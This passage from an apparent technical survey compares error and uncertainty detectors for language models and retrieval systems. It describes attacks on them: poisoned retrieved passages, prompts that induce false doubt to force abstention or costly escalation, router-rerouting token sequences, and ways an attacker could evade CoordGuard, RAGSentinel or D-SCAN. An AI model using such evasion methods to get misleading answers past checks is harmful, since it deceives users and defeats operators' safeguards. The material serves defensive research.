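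The label vote also uses information that most detectors lack, since a judge must recognise the malicious answer to label it. Ordinary semantic clustering could produce the same winner without those labels if it put all the refusals together. However, the DeBERTa audit suggests that refusals are the answers clustering is most likely to split between clusters.

### When doubt triggers abstention or a larger model

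An attacker can use false doubt to make a service withhold answers it would normally get right, without making the model state anything false. In the MisleadQA experiments, models instructed to abstain on conflicting evidence often did so when the prompt contained both a true and a false passage. Their decision to abstain didn't use a sampling score, but an entropy-based abstention rule would react to the same conflict if it made the sampled answers vary.

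Operators may respond to frequent abstentions by raising the threshold. If splits have raised most scores by 0.5 nats, raising the threshold by the same amount restores the usual number of answers. But wrong answers that the attack didn't affect then pass more easily, even after the attack stops. Operators should look for the cause of the extra doubt before changing the threshold.

Some systems send uncertain questions to a more expensive model instead. Suppose one answer from a small model costs 1 unit, ten samples cost 10, and one answer from a large model costs 30. If the system escalates 20% of questions, the average cost is $10 + 0.2 \times 30 = 16$ units. If false doubt raises that share to 60%, the average is 28. Once more than two thirds of questions escalate, the system costs more than sending every question straight to the large model.

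*Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on model routers, the components that choose which model answers a question. The attack uses short token sequences that, when added to any query, make routers choose the expensive model. It did not reduce answer quality, and it worked on several open-source and commercial routers, including ones whose internals the attacker couldn't see. An attacker can make the added text look probable to a language model, so a filter for unusual text is not an effective defence.

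*RerouteGuard* (2026) reports a similar attack that succeeded 41% of the time against one router on GSM8K, with 70.2% of queries going to the stronger model. It also considers the opposite attack, which sends queries to the weaker model to reduce answer quality. If the router used an uncertainty score, this second attack would correspond to false certainty.

Shafran and colleagues attacked routers that classify queries by complexity, and they don't mention a sampling score. The *RerouteGuard* results don't identify a sampling-based router either. Pishehvar and colleagues used discrete semantic entropy to decide when to escalate, but they tested it on ordinary mathematics problems. The router attacks therefore show that forcing escalation is practical, but they don't measure how hard it would be to do so by raising semantic entropy.

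### Remedies at the clustering stage

Reducing each answer to a short form before comparison removes the most obvious causes of splitting. A separate step can extract the city, date or quantity and put dates and units into a standard format. Extracting the short form after sampling is safer than asking the model for shorter answers, because a new instruction could change the answers. The extraction model should see the question and the answer but not the retrieved passages, which could mislead it too.

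Extraction should work best for questions with one short factual answer. Abbasli and colleagues' observation about TriviaQA suggests that short answers can still split, for example when one uses a person's full name and another a nickname. Extraction can also wrongly merge answers by dropping a qualification. A medical or legal system may need to keep "Rome, according to a disputed source" separate from "Rome". For longer answers, a builder could compare individual claims, although each comparison adds another chance of error.

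Graded similarity, as in kernel language entropy, limits how much a missed match inflates the uncertainty estimate. A simplified version that assigns the same similarity to every pair of clusters shows the trade-off.

| How ten answers split | Similarity 0 | Similarity 0.5 | Similarity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent answers in ten clusters | 2.30 | 1.68 | 0.50 |
| Equivalent answers in five clusters | 1.61 | 1.23 | 0.39 |
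| Two contradictory answers, five of each | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.20 |

The first column is ordinary semantic entropy in nats. At a similarity of 0.9, the false doubt in the second row falls below a 0.5-nat threshold, but so does the real disagreement in the third. The remedy works only if the similarity measure gives paraphrases high scores and contradictions low ones.

Nikitin and colleagues suggest computing similarity as a weighted sum of the entailment model's probabilities for "entailment" and "neutral". Compatible answers with different details would then count as partly similar, while recognised contradictions would score low. They also found that large values of the smoothing setting $t$ drive the entropy towards zero quickly as links between answers are added, so a poor choice of $t$ could hide disagreement even when the similarity scores are good.

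A stronger equivalence judge should reduce both kinds of mistake, but greater accuracy doesn't guarantee stable judgments. In tests by Verma and colleagues, GPT-3 was more accurate than BERT on the original pairs (80.9% against 72.1%), but its predictions changed on slightly more of the paraphrases. A judge that follows instructions may also follow those inside an answer, which a small classifier is less likely to do. This last risk is an inference.

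The judge can also change without any attack. McCabe and colleagues reproduced the GPT-3.5 version of clustering with GPT-4o-mini because OpenAI was retiring the older model. They measured how often each judge agreed with a human annotator on whether two answers matched, and they tested DeBERTa with and without the question. A builder can repeat that comparison on answers from the deployed system. Changing the judge can shift every score, so it also requires a new threshold.

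The comparison needs one set of pairs of equivalent answers that differ in length, detail, hedging, format or language, and another set of pairs that look alike but differ in a name, number or negation. For attacks on fact-checking models, *AtomEval* (2026) counts a rewritten claim only if it still makes the original claim. The same rule should decide which pairs belong in the first set. With 300 pairs in each set, a 10% error rate has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points.

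The tester should then insert these variations into saved sets of ten answers and recluster them. Rewording an answer should leave the score unchanged, while replacing one of ten agreeing answers with a contradictory one should raise it from 0 to 0.33 nats. Because the saved answers stay fixed, changes in the model's beliefs cannot affect this test of the clustering stage.

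## Estimators that compare rewordings and other models

Reclustering saved answers can expose faults in the clustering stage, but it can't help if a distorted prompt produced all the answers. Repeated samples share one prompt and one model, so a change to either affects them all. Some estimators therefore compare answers to several wordings of the question, or add answers from a second model.

Entropy shows what this adds. Let $C$ be the meaning of an answer and let $J$ record which wording or model produced it. Then

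$$H(C) = H(C \mid J) + I(C; J)$$

The first term is the average of the entropies within each wording or model, and repeated sampling with one wording and one model estimates only one of those entropies. The second term, the mutual information, measures how much the answer depends on the wording or model. Suppose an attacked model always answers "Milan" and a second model always answers "Rome". Ten samples from either model alone have an entropy of 0, but a pool of five samples from each has an entropy of 0.69 nats, all of it from the second term.

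*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) offers some indirect support for the idea that shared inputs cause shared errors. When answers were drawn independently from one model, there was no detectable pattern linking errors on different questions. A pattern appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples. The paper studies errors across questions, whereas a detector compares several answers to one question.

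Rewording the question or comparing answers from other models doesn't help much if every run receives the same poisoned passage. In the MisleadQA experiments, a false context on its own overturned about three quarters of correct answers. If two models each followed it on 75% of the questions that both had answered correctly, they would both follow it on at least half of them. A faithful rewording may also keep a hint from the user's question.

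### Rewording the question

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, made an early case for rewording. They had a language model write ten rewordings of each question and reject any that changed the meaning. The target model, GPT-3.5, then answered each one. A judge compared each new question and answer with the original pair, because "yes" to one wording can mean the same as "no" to another. With $x_0$ and $s_0$ for the original question and answer, and $x_j$ and $s_j$ for the reworded ones, the score is

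$$Z = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} D\big((x_0,s_0),(x_j,s_j)\big)$$

where $D$ is 0 if the two pairs mean the same and 1 if they don't. Like SelfCheckGPT, the method compares everything with one main answer and forms no clusters.

The first tests of the rewording method used two sets of 500 questions. Questions in the first set asked whether a number was prime, and those in the second asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. Self-checking, which drew ten more answers to the original question, had an AUROC of 65.9% on the first set and 56.1% on the second. Comparing answers across rewordings raised these to 99.4% and 99.7%.

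These two tasks may make rewording look better than it is. Every number in the first set was prime, so the right answer was always yes. A model that said yes to every reworded question would contradict all the wrong answers and support all the right ones. The AUROC would be 100% even if the model couldn't recognise a prime. The senator questions have the same weakness, because their right answer was always no.

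The gain was smaller on open questions. Zhang and colleagues hand-labelled 250 answers each for HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and rewording raised AUROC from 74.2% to 81.3% on HotpotQA and from 70.5% to 77.2% on Natural Questions. The senator result also depended on the model. With a fixed threshold, rewording detected 97.0% of the false answers from GPT-3.5, but only 61.6% of those from GPT-4 and 66.3% of those from PaLM 2.

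They also asked a second model, either Falcon-7B or Guanaco-33B, the original and reworded questions. Falcon-7B caught 89.8% of the false answers about primes but only 21.0% of those about senators, and Guanaco-33B caught 94.4% and 45.6%. The senator rates were lower because both models refused many of those questions. Adding their answers to GPT-3.5's lowered the senator catch rate from 97.0% to about 85%, so the method needs a second model that knows the subject well enough to answer.

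### Rewording with reasoning models

Later results are much less favourable. Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models*, compared rewording with repeated sampling on four models that write out their reasoning before answering. One was the commercial model GPT-5.6 Luna, and the other three had open weights. The questions came from two difficult academic benchmarks and a task of guessing the gender of a post's author. Each method used ten answers per question, with self-consistency as the confidence score.

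The comparison covered three calibration measures across 12 combinations of model and question set, giving 36 tests. Rewording was significantly better than repeated sampling in 3 tests and significantly worse in 3. At the 5% significance level used, about two of the 36 tests would be significant by chance if the methods were equally good. Stronger changes to the input, applied only to harmless questions, significantly improved calibration in up to 18 of the 36 tests.

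Rewording did make the answers more varied, significantly raising their entropy in 9 of the 12 combinations, so the extra variety must often have carried little information about which answers were wrong. In the worst case, DeepSeek-R1-32B on graduate-level questions, average entropy rose from 0.32 to 0.84 while accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.29. Biéchy and colleagues suspect that the rewordings had damaged the questions. Calibration error (ECE) still fell from 0.33 to 0.28, because a model can become less sure and less accurate but slightly better calibrated. A builder who looked only at ECE would have counted the rewording as an improvement.

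The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues mainly measured how well the score ranked answers, while Biéchy and colleagues measured calibration. Zhang and colleagues also wrote their rewordings at temperature 0 and filtered them for meaning, whereas Biéchy and colleagues describe no such filter and had each model reword its own questions, at a temperature of 1.5 for the three open-weight models. The newer result is still a good reason to test rewording on the deployed model before adopting it. Writing and answering each rewording doubled the number of calls and used 63% more tokens than repeated sampling.

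### Errors that models share

Comparing answers with a second model exposes a mistake only if the second model doesn't repeat it. Tan and colleagues found little overlap between two models' self-consistent errors, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. Errors were substantially more correlated among more accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. Replacing both models with more accurate ones could therefore make their remaining errors harder to catch by comparison.

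In *Anchor and Check*, Chejarla (2026) measured how often different kinds of second answer repeat a mistake. The study used eight open-weight models from four families, paired by size across families, and 1,000 questions from each of six sets. The table gives the percentage of wrong greedy answers that each kind of second answer repeated, averaged over the eight models.

| Question set | Another sample from the same model | Same model, different prompt | Second model |
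|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 72 | 54 | 44 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 77 | 49 | 41 |
| GSM8K | 46 | 43 | 32 |
| SVAMP (short arithmetic problems) | 43 | 39 | 30 |
| TriviaQA | 46 | 37 | 22 |
| NQ-Open (Natural Questions) | 41 | 27 | 19 |

On every set, the second model repeated fewer mistakes than another sample did, but its errors were far from independent. On MMLU the models were wrong about 19.5% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, a second model would repeat a given wrong answer at most that often, but it did so 44% of the time. Some questions may be hard for every model or have a tempting wrong option. A few may have a mistake in the answer key, in which case both models were right.

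Second models also failed to confirm more of the correct answers than new samples from the same model did, 33% compared with 17% on NQ-Open. Checking with a second model can therefore reduce false certainty but cast doubt on more correct answers.

### A classifier that reads a second model's internal states

Tan and colleagues built a cross-model probe that doesn't require the second model to write anything. The second model, called the verifier, reads the question and the first model's answer. A small classifier then estimates the chance of an error from the verifier's hidden states, the numbers it computes while reading. Another classifier does the same with the answering model's hidden states, and a weight $\lambda$, chosen on validation data, combines the two scores:

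$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{answering}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{verifier}}$$

On test sets whose errors were all self-consistent, adding the verifier raised AUROC by 1.5 to 8.2 percentage points when the classifiers trained and ran on the same question set. When they trained on one set and ran on the other, the gain was 5.0 to 10.0 points, bringing AUROC to between 0.79 and 0.88. Semantic entropy was close to chance on these errors.

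The gain may come partly from using a more capable model, not just a different one. On science questions, the classifier on Qwen2.5-7B's own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825 for that model's answers. A verifier from another family, Llama-3.1-70B, raised this to 0.879, and one from the same family, Qwen2.5-72B, raised it to 0.869. With the larger Qwen model, the best weight was $\lambda = 1$, so the combined score ignored the answering model.

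The full method needs labelled answers for training and the hidden states of both models, which most commercial services don't provide. But the result for $\lambda = 1$ suggests that an open-weight verifier could check a closed model's answers using only the verifier's hidden states. In Tan and colleagues' setup, the verifier reads only the question and answer, so in a RAG system it could work without the retrieved passages. Nobody seems to have tested whether leaving out the passages helps when one of them is poisoned.

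### Anchor and Check

Chejarla's own detector uses two or three answers instead of five or ten. The target model first gives a greedy answer, called the anchor, which is always the answer the system returns. The same model then answers a different prompt, and a second model answers the original prompt, both greedily. The different prompt reverses the order of multiple-choice options, asks for the equations first in mathematics problems, or asks for the key fact behind a short answer. The system acts on the anchor only if every answer matches it, and otherwise sends the question for review.

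To make the comparison fair, Chejarla also let semantic entropy draw its samples from both models. The table gives AUROC averaged over all combinations of model and question set. The third column is based on errors in the answer each method returns, which for entropy is the most common sampled answer. The last column is based on errors in the anchor for every method, which requires one extra call for the entropy methods because they don't otherwise produce the anchor.

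| Method | Calls | Errors in the returned answer | Errors in the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor and another sample | 2 | 0.754 | 0.756 |
| Anchor and second model | 2 | 0.819 | 0.820 |
| Entropy, one sample from each model | 2 | 0.842 | 0.784 |
| Anchor, different prompt and second model | 3 | 0.852 | 0.852 |
| Entropy, one model | 3 | 0.808 | 0.775 |
| Entropy, two models | 3 | 0.849 | 0.813 |
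| Anchor and three checks | 4 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Entropy, one model | 5 | 0.824 | 0.802 |
| Entropy, two models | 5 | 0.852 | 0.837 |
| Entropy, one model | 10 | 0.829 | 0.824 |
| Entropy, two models | 10 | 0.846 | 0.851 |

Three samples split between two models detected errors better than ten samples from one model when each method was judged on its own answer. Anchor and Check was behind two-model entropy at two calls and 0.4 points ahead at three, but the 95% interval for that lead runs from −0.5 to 1.2, so the data don't show which is better at three calls.

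The ranking changes in the last column because sampling at a temperature of 0.8 sometimes produces a wrong answer that greedy decoding would have avoided. Detecting these mistakes raises two-model entropy's score in the third column but not in the last. Many systems show users the low-temperature answer, as Farquhar and colleagues did, so the last column is more relevant to them. In that column, three-call Anchor and Check was 3.9 points ahead of entropy over three samples from two models. Most of that lead came from the choice of answers to compare, since computing entropy over the same three greedy answers gave an AUROC of 0.846, 0.6 points below Anchor and Check.

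On CommonsenseQA, which was not used in the design, Anchor and Check had an AUROC of 0.800 with three calls, compared with 0.751 for entropy over ten samples from one model.

All of these scores use the model's stated confidence to break ties. An attacker could distort that confidence by instructing the model to sound sure, without changing any answer. Without the tie-breaker, three-call Anchor and Check fell to 0.826 and ten-sample entropy from one model fell to 0.784, so Anchor and Check's advantage didn't depend on stated confidence. Chejarla doesn't report results for two-model entropy without the tie-breaker.

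Under its strict rule, the three-call system acted on 70.1% of questions, and 5.4% of those answers were wrong, compared with 23.6% of all answers. It still acted on 16% of all wrong answers. When Chejarla repeated the calls, the decision to act changed on 5.2% of questions because the hosted service didn't always return the same output, even with greedy decoding. The equivalent decision for five-sample entropy changed on 9.9%.

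Chejarla also adapted an ordering from earlier work, in which the system samples the target model three times and calls the second model only if those answers disagree. This used 3.46 calls on average, slightly more than the three-call system, and its AUROC of 0.795 for errors in the anchor was 5.7 points lower. It is an especially poor choice against false certainty, because if an attack makes all the target model's samples agree, the system never calls the second model, whose answer might have differed.

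### Rerunning the comparison with an entailment model

The main results used exact matching that ignored punctuation, capitalization and articles, so paraphrases counted as different answers. Chejarla therefore reran the two short-answer sets, TriviaQA and NQ-Open, using a small DeBERTa entailment model to check whether answers matched.

AUROC fell by 1.1 to 2.6 points on those sets for every method that compares answers. It fell from 0.824 to 0.808 for five-sample entropy from one model, and from 0.837 to 0.820 for three-call Anchor and Check. The differences between methods over all six sets changed by at most 0.4 points, so exact matching doesn't explain the main findings.

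One possible reason for the decline is that the entailment model merged some answers wrongly. In an audit of 200 merged pairs, a single rater judged 175 merges acceptable, 9 debatable and 16 (8%) clearly wrong. Ten of the wrong merges joined different short names, such as "kiwano" and "kiwi". The 8% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and a larger entailment model might do better. The audit covered only merged pairs, so it doesn't measure how often the model kept matching answers apart.

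A wrong merge is particularly harmful when the second model's answer is correct. If the anchor answer is "kiwi" and the second model correctly answers "kiwano", merging them turns a useful disagreement into apparent support for the wrong answer. Entropy over ten samples has more pairs that could be merged wrongly, but Anchor and Check makes only two comparisons, so one wrong merge can remove the only sign of a problem. Chejarla didn't measure how these merges affected each method.

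### Combining many signals

Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026) combine rewording with many other signals in *BEACON*, but their comparison doesn't show what rewording contributes. They trained a classifier on 31 measurements and compared it with single untrained scores. The classifier's AUROC was 0.81, against 0.60 for semantic entropy, but training could account for much of the difference.

The share of wrong answers also ranged from 27% to 85% across the seven question sets, so a classifier could raise its AUROC on the combined data by recognising which set a question came from. When Bera and colleagues trained and tested within one set at a time, AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.75. The paper's title includes "cross-model", but all the measurements came from Mistral-7B, so the results can't show whether a second model helps. The full method needs 28 to 30 calls and a reduced version needs five,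 and neither was tested against an attack.

### Attacks these designs should expose

The papers tested these designs on ordinary errors. The manipulations in the table's second column follow from how each design works, but no paper tested whether its design resists them.

| Design | Should expose | Would probably miss | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | A wording chosen because the model answers it wrongly | An error that survives rewording, or a hint that the rewordings keep | About 20 calls for ten answers, plus any checks of meaning |
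| Rewording with a second model (SAC3) | The same, and tampering with the target model's weights | An error that both models make | Up to 30 answers, plus calls to write and compare rewordings |
| Cross-model probe | An error specific to the answering model | An error that the verifier also accepts | One pass through the verifier, with no extra answers |
| Anchor and Check | An attack that depends on option order or on one model | A question wording that misleads both models | 3 calls |

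Anchor and Check varies the prompt by changing the instructions or the order of options, but it keeps the question's wording, so the varied prompt offers little protection against an attack like *SECA*, which searches for a harmful wording. The second model might detect such an attack, but only if the wording doesn't mislead it too.

Rewording should be more useful there. Suppose a detector asks ten rewordings of a question once each and has a threshold of 0.5 nats, so it withholds the answer if two or more responses differ from the rest. If the model gives the attacker's wrong answer to half of all rewordings, that answer passes only about 1% of the time. If the model gives it to 90% of them, it passes 74% of the time. The attacker therefore has to find a question that the model gets wrong however it is worded, instead of relying on one unlucky wording.

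Such questions exist without any attack, so better performance on ordinary errors isn't evidence that a detector resists attack. Average detection rates describe errors that arise without an attacker, whereas an attacker can discard every error the detector catches. In Chejarla's experiments, five-sample entropy with a rule that all answers must agree missed about 25% of errors, and three-call Anchor and Check missed 16%. An attacker who collected wrong answers at random would need about four on average to get one past the first detector and about six to get one past the second. The second detector is clearly better in normal use, but it adds little work for an attacker who can try many questions.

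Comparing rewordings and other models may make false doubt easier to produce. Anchor and Check withholds an answer if any call disagrees, so an attacker has to change only one of the three answers. A weak second model makes this easier, as does a rewording step that changes the meaning of unusual questions.

A direct test would let the attacker query the whole detector, including the rewording step and the second model. The attacker would search for wordings that produce the same wrong answer in every call, and the tester would measure how often those wordings succeed with newly generated rewordings and answers. Running the same search against plain repeated sampling, with the same number of attempts, would show how much protection the extra calls add.

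## Estimators that inspect the context, token probabilities and internal states

A detector can vary the passages in the prompt instead of rewording the question or adding a second model. It can have the model answer with and without the retrieved text, or from each passage separately. Other estimators do not change the prompt and use information beyond the generated text, such as token probabilities, logits or attention weights.

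### Answering with and without the passages

Suppose a model always answers "Rome" from memory and always answers "Milan" when the prompt includes the retrieved passages. Ten answers sampled with the passages have an entropy of zero, but comparing them with an answer from memory shows that the passages changed the answer.

However, retrieval is supposed to change answers. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu, Web Conference 2027) tested Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions. The model answered 15.5% of the questions correctly from memory and 32.8% with five untampered passages. Retrieval must therefore have corrected the answers to at least 17.3% of the questions, more than half of the model's correct answers with passages. A rule that accepted an answer only when the model gave the same one with and without passages would have withheld all of those corrections.

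The size of the change doesn't help much either, because correct and misleading context both greatly changed the answers that Zhou and colleagues sampled. A change is most suspicious when the model gave the same answer every time without the passages, but that answer could be an outdated fact that retrieval has corrected.

Removing one passage at a time can show where a change came from. If the answer returns to "Rome" only when the third passage is missing, a reviewer should check that passage. This method fails when two false passages make the same claim, because removing either one leaves the other in the prompt. Having the model answer from each passage alone avoids the problem but requires one call per passage.

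The table shows the entropy over five such answers, assuming the model always repeats the claim in its passage. In the last column, the genuine passages don't contain the answer, so the model responds "I don't know" and the detector drops those refusals.

| False passages out of five | Most common answer if the others are right | Entropy if the others are right (nats) | Entropy if the others are silent (nats) |
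|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | Right | 0.67 | 0 |
| 3 | Wrong | 0.67 | 0 |
| 4 | Wrong | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

With three false passages, a majority vote returns the attacker's answer, but the entropy is still 0.67 nats, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 nats would withhold it. Abstention can therefore work when voting fails, provided that the genuine passages contain the answer. If they don't, a single false passage produces complete agreement on the attacker's answer. A detector should record how many passages supported the answer as well as how closely the answers agreed.

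### RobustRAG's vote and its guarantee

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, a defence based on this kind of isolation. RobustRAG splits the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group, and combines the answers so that no single group has much influence.

For short answers, RobustRAG extracts keywords from each response and counts each keyword at most once per response. It keeps the keywords with high counts and asks the model to answer again using only those. For longer text, RobustRAG sums the groups' next-token probabilities at every step and normally chooses the token with the highest total. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a group with a false passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

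The guarantee is easiest to follow for a multiple-choice question with one passage per group. Suppose the attacker injects $k'$ passages, which push the $k'$ lowest-ranked genuine passages out of the prompt. Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the votes for the two leading options among the genuine passages that remain. The attacker cannot change the winner if

$$n_1 - n_2 > k'$$

If one of ten passages is an injection, nine genuine votes remain. If they split 5–3–1, the lead is two and one false vote can't overturn it. If they split 4–3–2, one false vote can produce a tie, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

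This calculation requires knowing which passages are genuine, so researchers can do it on test questions but an operator can't during an attack. An operator who assumes at most $k'$ false passages can apply a similar rule to the votes cast. If the observed lead exceeds $k'$, the winner also leads among the genuine passages in the prompt. If it exceeds $2k'$, the winner would also have won before the attack, even if every displaced passage had supported the runner-up.

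Xiang and colleagues note that the problem is solvable only when useful genuine passages outnumber malicious ones. Nine genuine passages therefore provide little protection if only one of them contains the answer. The main experiments used one malicious passage out of ten because they considered an attacker unlikely to control most of a search engine's top results.

On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack and had a guaranteed accuracy of 38%. Ordinary RAG answered 69% correctly and had no guarantee. RobustRAG lowered the success rate of two known types of attack from over 90% to about 10%. Its guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the system, which is much stronger than a result against a fixed list of attacks. But the guarantee covers the correctness of the answer, not an uncertainty score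 computed from the votes. An attacker who can't change the winning answer may still reduce its lead enough to make the system abstain.

Larger groups let the model combine facts from several passages, but they leave fewer votes. *PRA-RAG* (2026) instead draws overlapping subsets of three passages from eight and combines the results. Its protection depends heavily on how many false passages reach the prompt. The default test poisons one of the eight (20%, rounded down), so a random subset of three avoids the false passage 62.5% of the time. With three false passages, only 17.9% of subsets would be clean.

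### When false passages form a majority

Li and colleagues measured how often false passages reach the prompt in a coordinated attack. For each question, a language model wrote three differently worded passages supporting the same wrong answer. The prompt had room for five passages, chosen from these three and 50 genuine search results. At least one false passage got in 94.1% of the time, and all three got in 52.9% of the time. An attacker who alters a tiny part of a document collection can therefore supply most of what the model reads.

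The 52.9% figure is for passages inserted directly into the list of 50 candidates. When the false passages had to pass the first search step like any other document, at least one reached the prompt 76.6% of the time and all three did 19.9% of the time. The 19.9% figure is a better estimate for an attacker who can only add documents to the collection, though it is still large.

The next table gives the attack's success rate when at least one inserted passage reached the prompt, and the accuracy without an attack.

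| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.576 | 0.328 |
| Consistency-based aggregation | 0.512 | 0.216 |
| CoordGuard, always filtering | 0.167 | 0.192 |
| CoordGuard, filtering above a threshold | 0.331 | 0.315 |

The second row is a short-answer version of RobustRAG that picks the largest group of matching answers. The attack success rate against it was 0.228 with one false passage, 0.519 with two and 0.591 with three. These results are consistent with the guarantee, since the attack often breaks the guarantee's condition. Two false passages out of five can form the largest group because the three genuine ones may give no answer or different answers.

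CoordGuard, Li and colleagues' own defence, looks for passages that are unusually similar to each other and relevant to the question. Let $S_{ij}$ be the similarity between two passages' embeddings, and let $s_i$ be the similarity between passage $i$ and the question. Each pair gets the weight

$$W_{ij} = S_{ij}\,\min(s_i, s_j)$$

CoordGuard rescales these weights using their median and spread for that question, then links pairs above a cutoff. Linked passages form groups, and CoordGuard removes the highest-scoring group before the model answers, without assessing whether any passage is true.

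In the always-on mode, CoordGuard removed passages from 92% of poisoned prompts and 90% of clean ones, deleting about half of the five passages on average. It therefore acts more like a rule for deleting the tightest cluster than like a detector. On clean Natural Questions, accuracy fell from 0.328 to 0.192 because that cluster was often the only evidence for the right answer. On HotpotQA, the filter lowered clean accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points and reduced attack success from 0.735 to 0.309. Deleting the same number of passages at random was far less effective.

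The threshold version filters only when the group's score is higher than 80% of the scores from clean retrievals. It keeps nearly all the clean accuracy but lets through about twice as many attacks. Across seven embedding models, the score distinguished poisoned from clean prompts with an AUROC of only 0.66 to 0.74, because genuine passages about the same fact also form tight groups.

Removing the false passages doesn't necessarily restore the right answer. In cases where the attack had worked without a defense, always-on filtering produced the right answer 21.0% of the time, left the attacker's answer in place 12.2% of the time, and led to some third answer 60.8% of the time. Semantic entropy might be useful here, since a model whose evidence has been removed may guess differently from sample to sample. Li and colleagues used greedy decoding, so their results can't show whether this happens.

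### Two filters with opposite assumptions

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, assume nearly the opposite, that genuine passages cluster together and poisoned ones are the outliers. A separate open model reads the question alone and then with each passage, and the defence records how the model's hidden state changes. RAGSentinel subtracts the average change and finds the centre of the resulting values with a geometric median, which a minority of extreme points can't move far. It then discards passages far from the centre and keeps at most half of the originals, rounded up.

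RAGSentinel also has a guarantee, but it requires more than a majority of genuine passages. The genuine passages must produce similar changes in the hidden state, and every false passage must be far enough from all of them. Quan and colleagues present this separation as a condition for the method to work and don't claim that every false statement meets it. If three of five passages are false and mutually consistent, the majority condition fails and the filter may keep exactly those three.

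CoordGuard has the reverse weakness: it is worse at stopping a lone false passage, which cannot form a suspicious group with others. In an experiment that varied only the number of false passages in the prompt, the success rate of attacks against it was 0.213 with one false passage, 0.067 with two and 0.081 with three. Builders should therefore test both isolated and coordinated injections, since a filter tuned to one may do poorly on the other.

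Both papers also tested attackers who adapted to the defence, but the tests were limited. Li and colleagues let an attacker choose among candidate passages to lower CoordGuard's score while keeping the attack effective. This raised attack success against always-on filtering to only 0.23, but less coordinated wording raised it to 0.290. The team did not optimise passages against the whole system. Quan and colleagues report that RAGSentinel stayed effective against attackers who knew its procedure but couldn't query the separate model that reads the passages, though an attacker who guessed which public model the defender used could run it offline.

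### Attention to each passage

Ren and colleagues built a detector called D-SCAN around the concentrated attention they had observed in poisoned prompts. Attention weights indicate how strongly the model draws on each earlier token as it writes a new one. D-SCAN adds up the weights directed at each passage and divides by the passage's length. With $\hat w_i$ for passage $i$'s share of the total, the entropy of attention over $K$ passages is

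$$H_{\text{doc}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \hat w_i \ln \hat w_i$$

If five passages receive equal shares of attention, the entropy is 1.61 nats. If one passage receives 0.8 and the others 0.05 each, the entropy falls to 0.78 nats. D-SCAN feeds this entropy and other attention measures into a linear classifier trained on poisoned and clean examples.

The test sets contained equal numbers of clean and poisoned prompts, and the table gives the AUROC for telling them apart. Two of the five passages in each poisoned prompt were again false. Questions in MuSiQue, as in the other two sets, require several facts. The last two rows come from asking a language model directly whether the context was poisoned.

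| Detector | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-SCAN, ten samples | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| D-SCAN, one sample | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

These figures measure how well poisoned context is detected, not wrong answers, so they aren't comparable with the AUROC of semantic entropy on ordinary questions. D-SCAN can flag an attack that failed to change the answer. That helps find a bad document, but a system that abstains on every flag would withhold some right answers.

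With one sample, D-SCAN was only slightly better than Qwen2.5-7B as a judge, which needed no training or access to attention weights. Other judges, including the larger Qwen2.5-14B, did much worse, at 0.63 to 0.73. A builder would therefore need labelled examples to find a good judge, just as D-SCAN needs them for its classifier.

Attention could also be concentrated without an attack. On a simple question, one genuine passage may state the answer while the other four are irrelevant, and a good model should concentrate on that passage. All three question sets require combining facts from several sources, which favours spread-out attention in clean prompts. D-SCAN might therefore raise more false alarms on single-fact questions.

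No attacker in these experiments tried to evade D-SCAN. Someone who knew how it worked could write passages that drew less attention, or poison more passages so that attention spread across several false sources. D-SCAN also requires the answering model's attention weights, which rules out most commercial services.

### Repeating an answer placed in the prompt

How a model responds to an answer in its prompt may also indicate something about what it knows. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* to separate two reasons for an uncertain next token. The model may lack a fact that has one right answer, as in "The capital of Australia is", or the text may have many reasonable continuations, as in "For breakfast she had".

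Their test works as follows:

1. Take several likely next tokens from the model.
2. For each one, build a prompt containing the original text, that token, a separator and the original text again.
3. Measure the entropy of the model's next token after the second copy.
4. Keep the lowest entropy across the candidates.

If the model lacks a fact, it should tend to repeat the answer from the first copy, which lowers the entropy. The entropy should stay higher if the text has many good continuations, because one example shouldn't rule out the others.

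Ahdritz and colleagues used a much larger model as a proxy for ground truth. If the larger model was confident about a token, they labelled the smaller model's uncertainty about it as missing knowledge. The repetition test predicted these labels better than chance. But the larger model also lacks some knowledge, and both models may have learned the same false claim. The approach also works on individual tokens and ignores differences in meaning between whole answers.

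These assumptions are a problem in an attack, because a poisoned passage already puts an answer in the prompt and the model may be certain before the test begins. Running the test without the passages would make more sense, since it might identify questions on which the model will repeat whatever answer it is given. Such questions are risky when a passage is false, but retrieval is also most useful for them. A strong tendency to repeat an answer therefore shows that the model depends on the context, not that it has made an error.

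### Signals that remain when all samples agree

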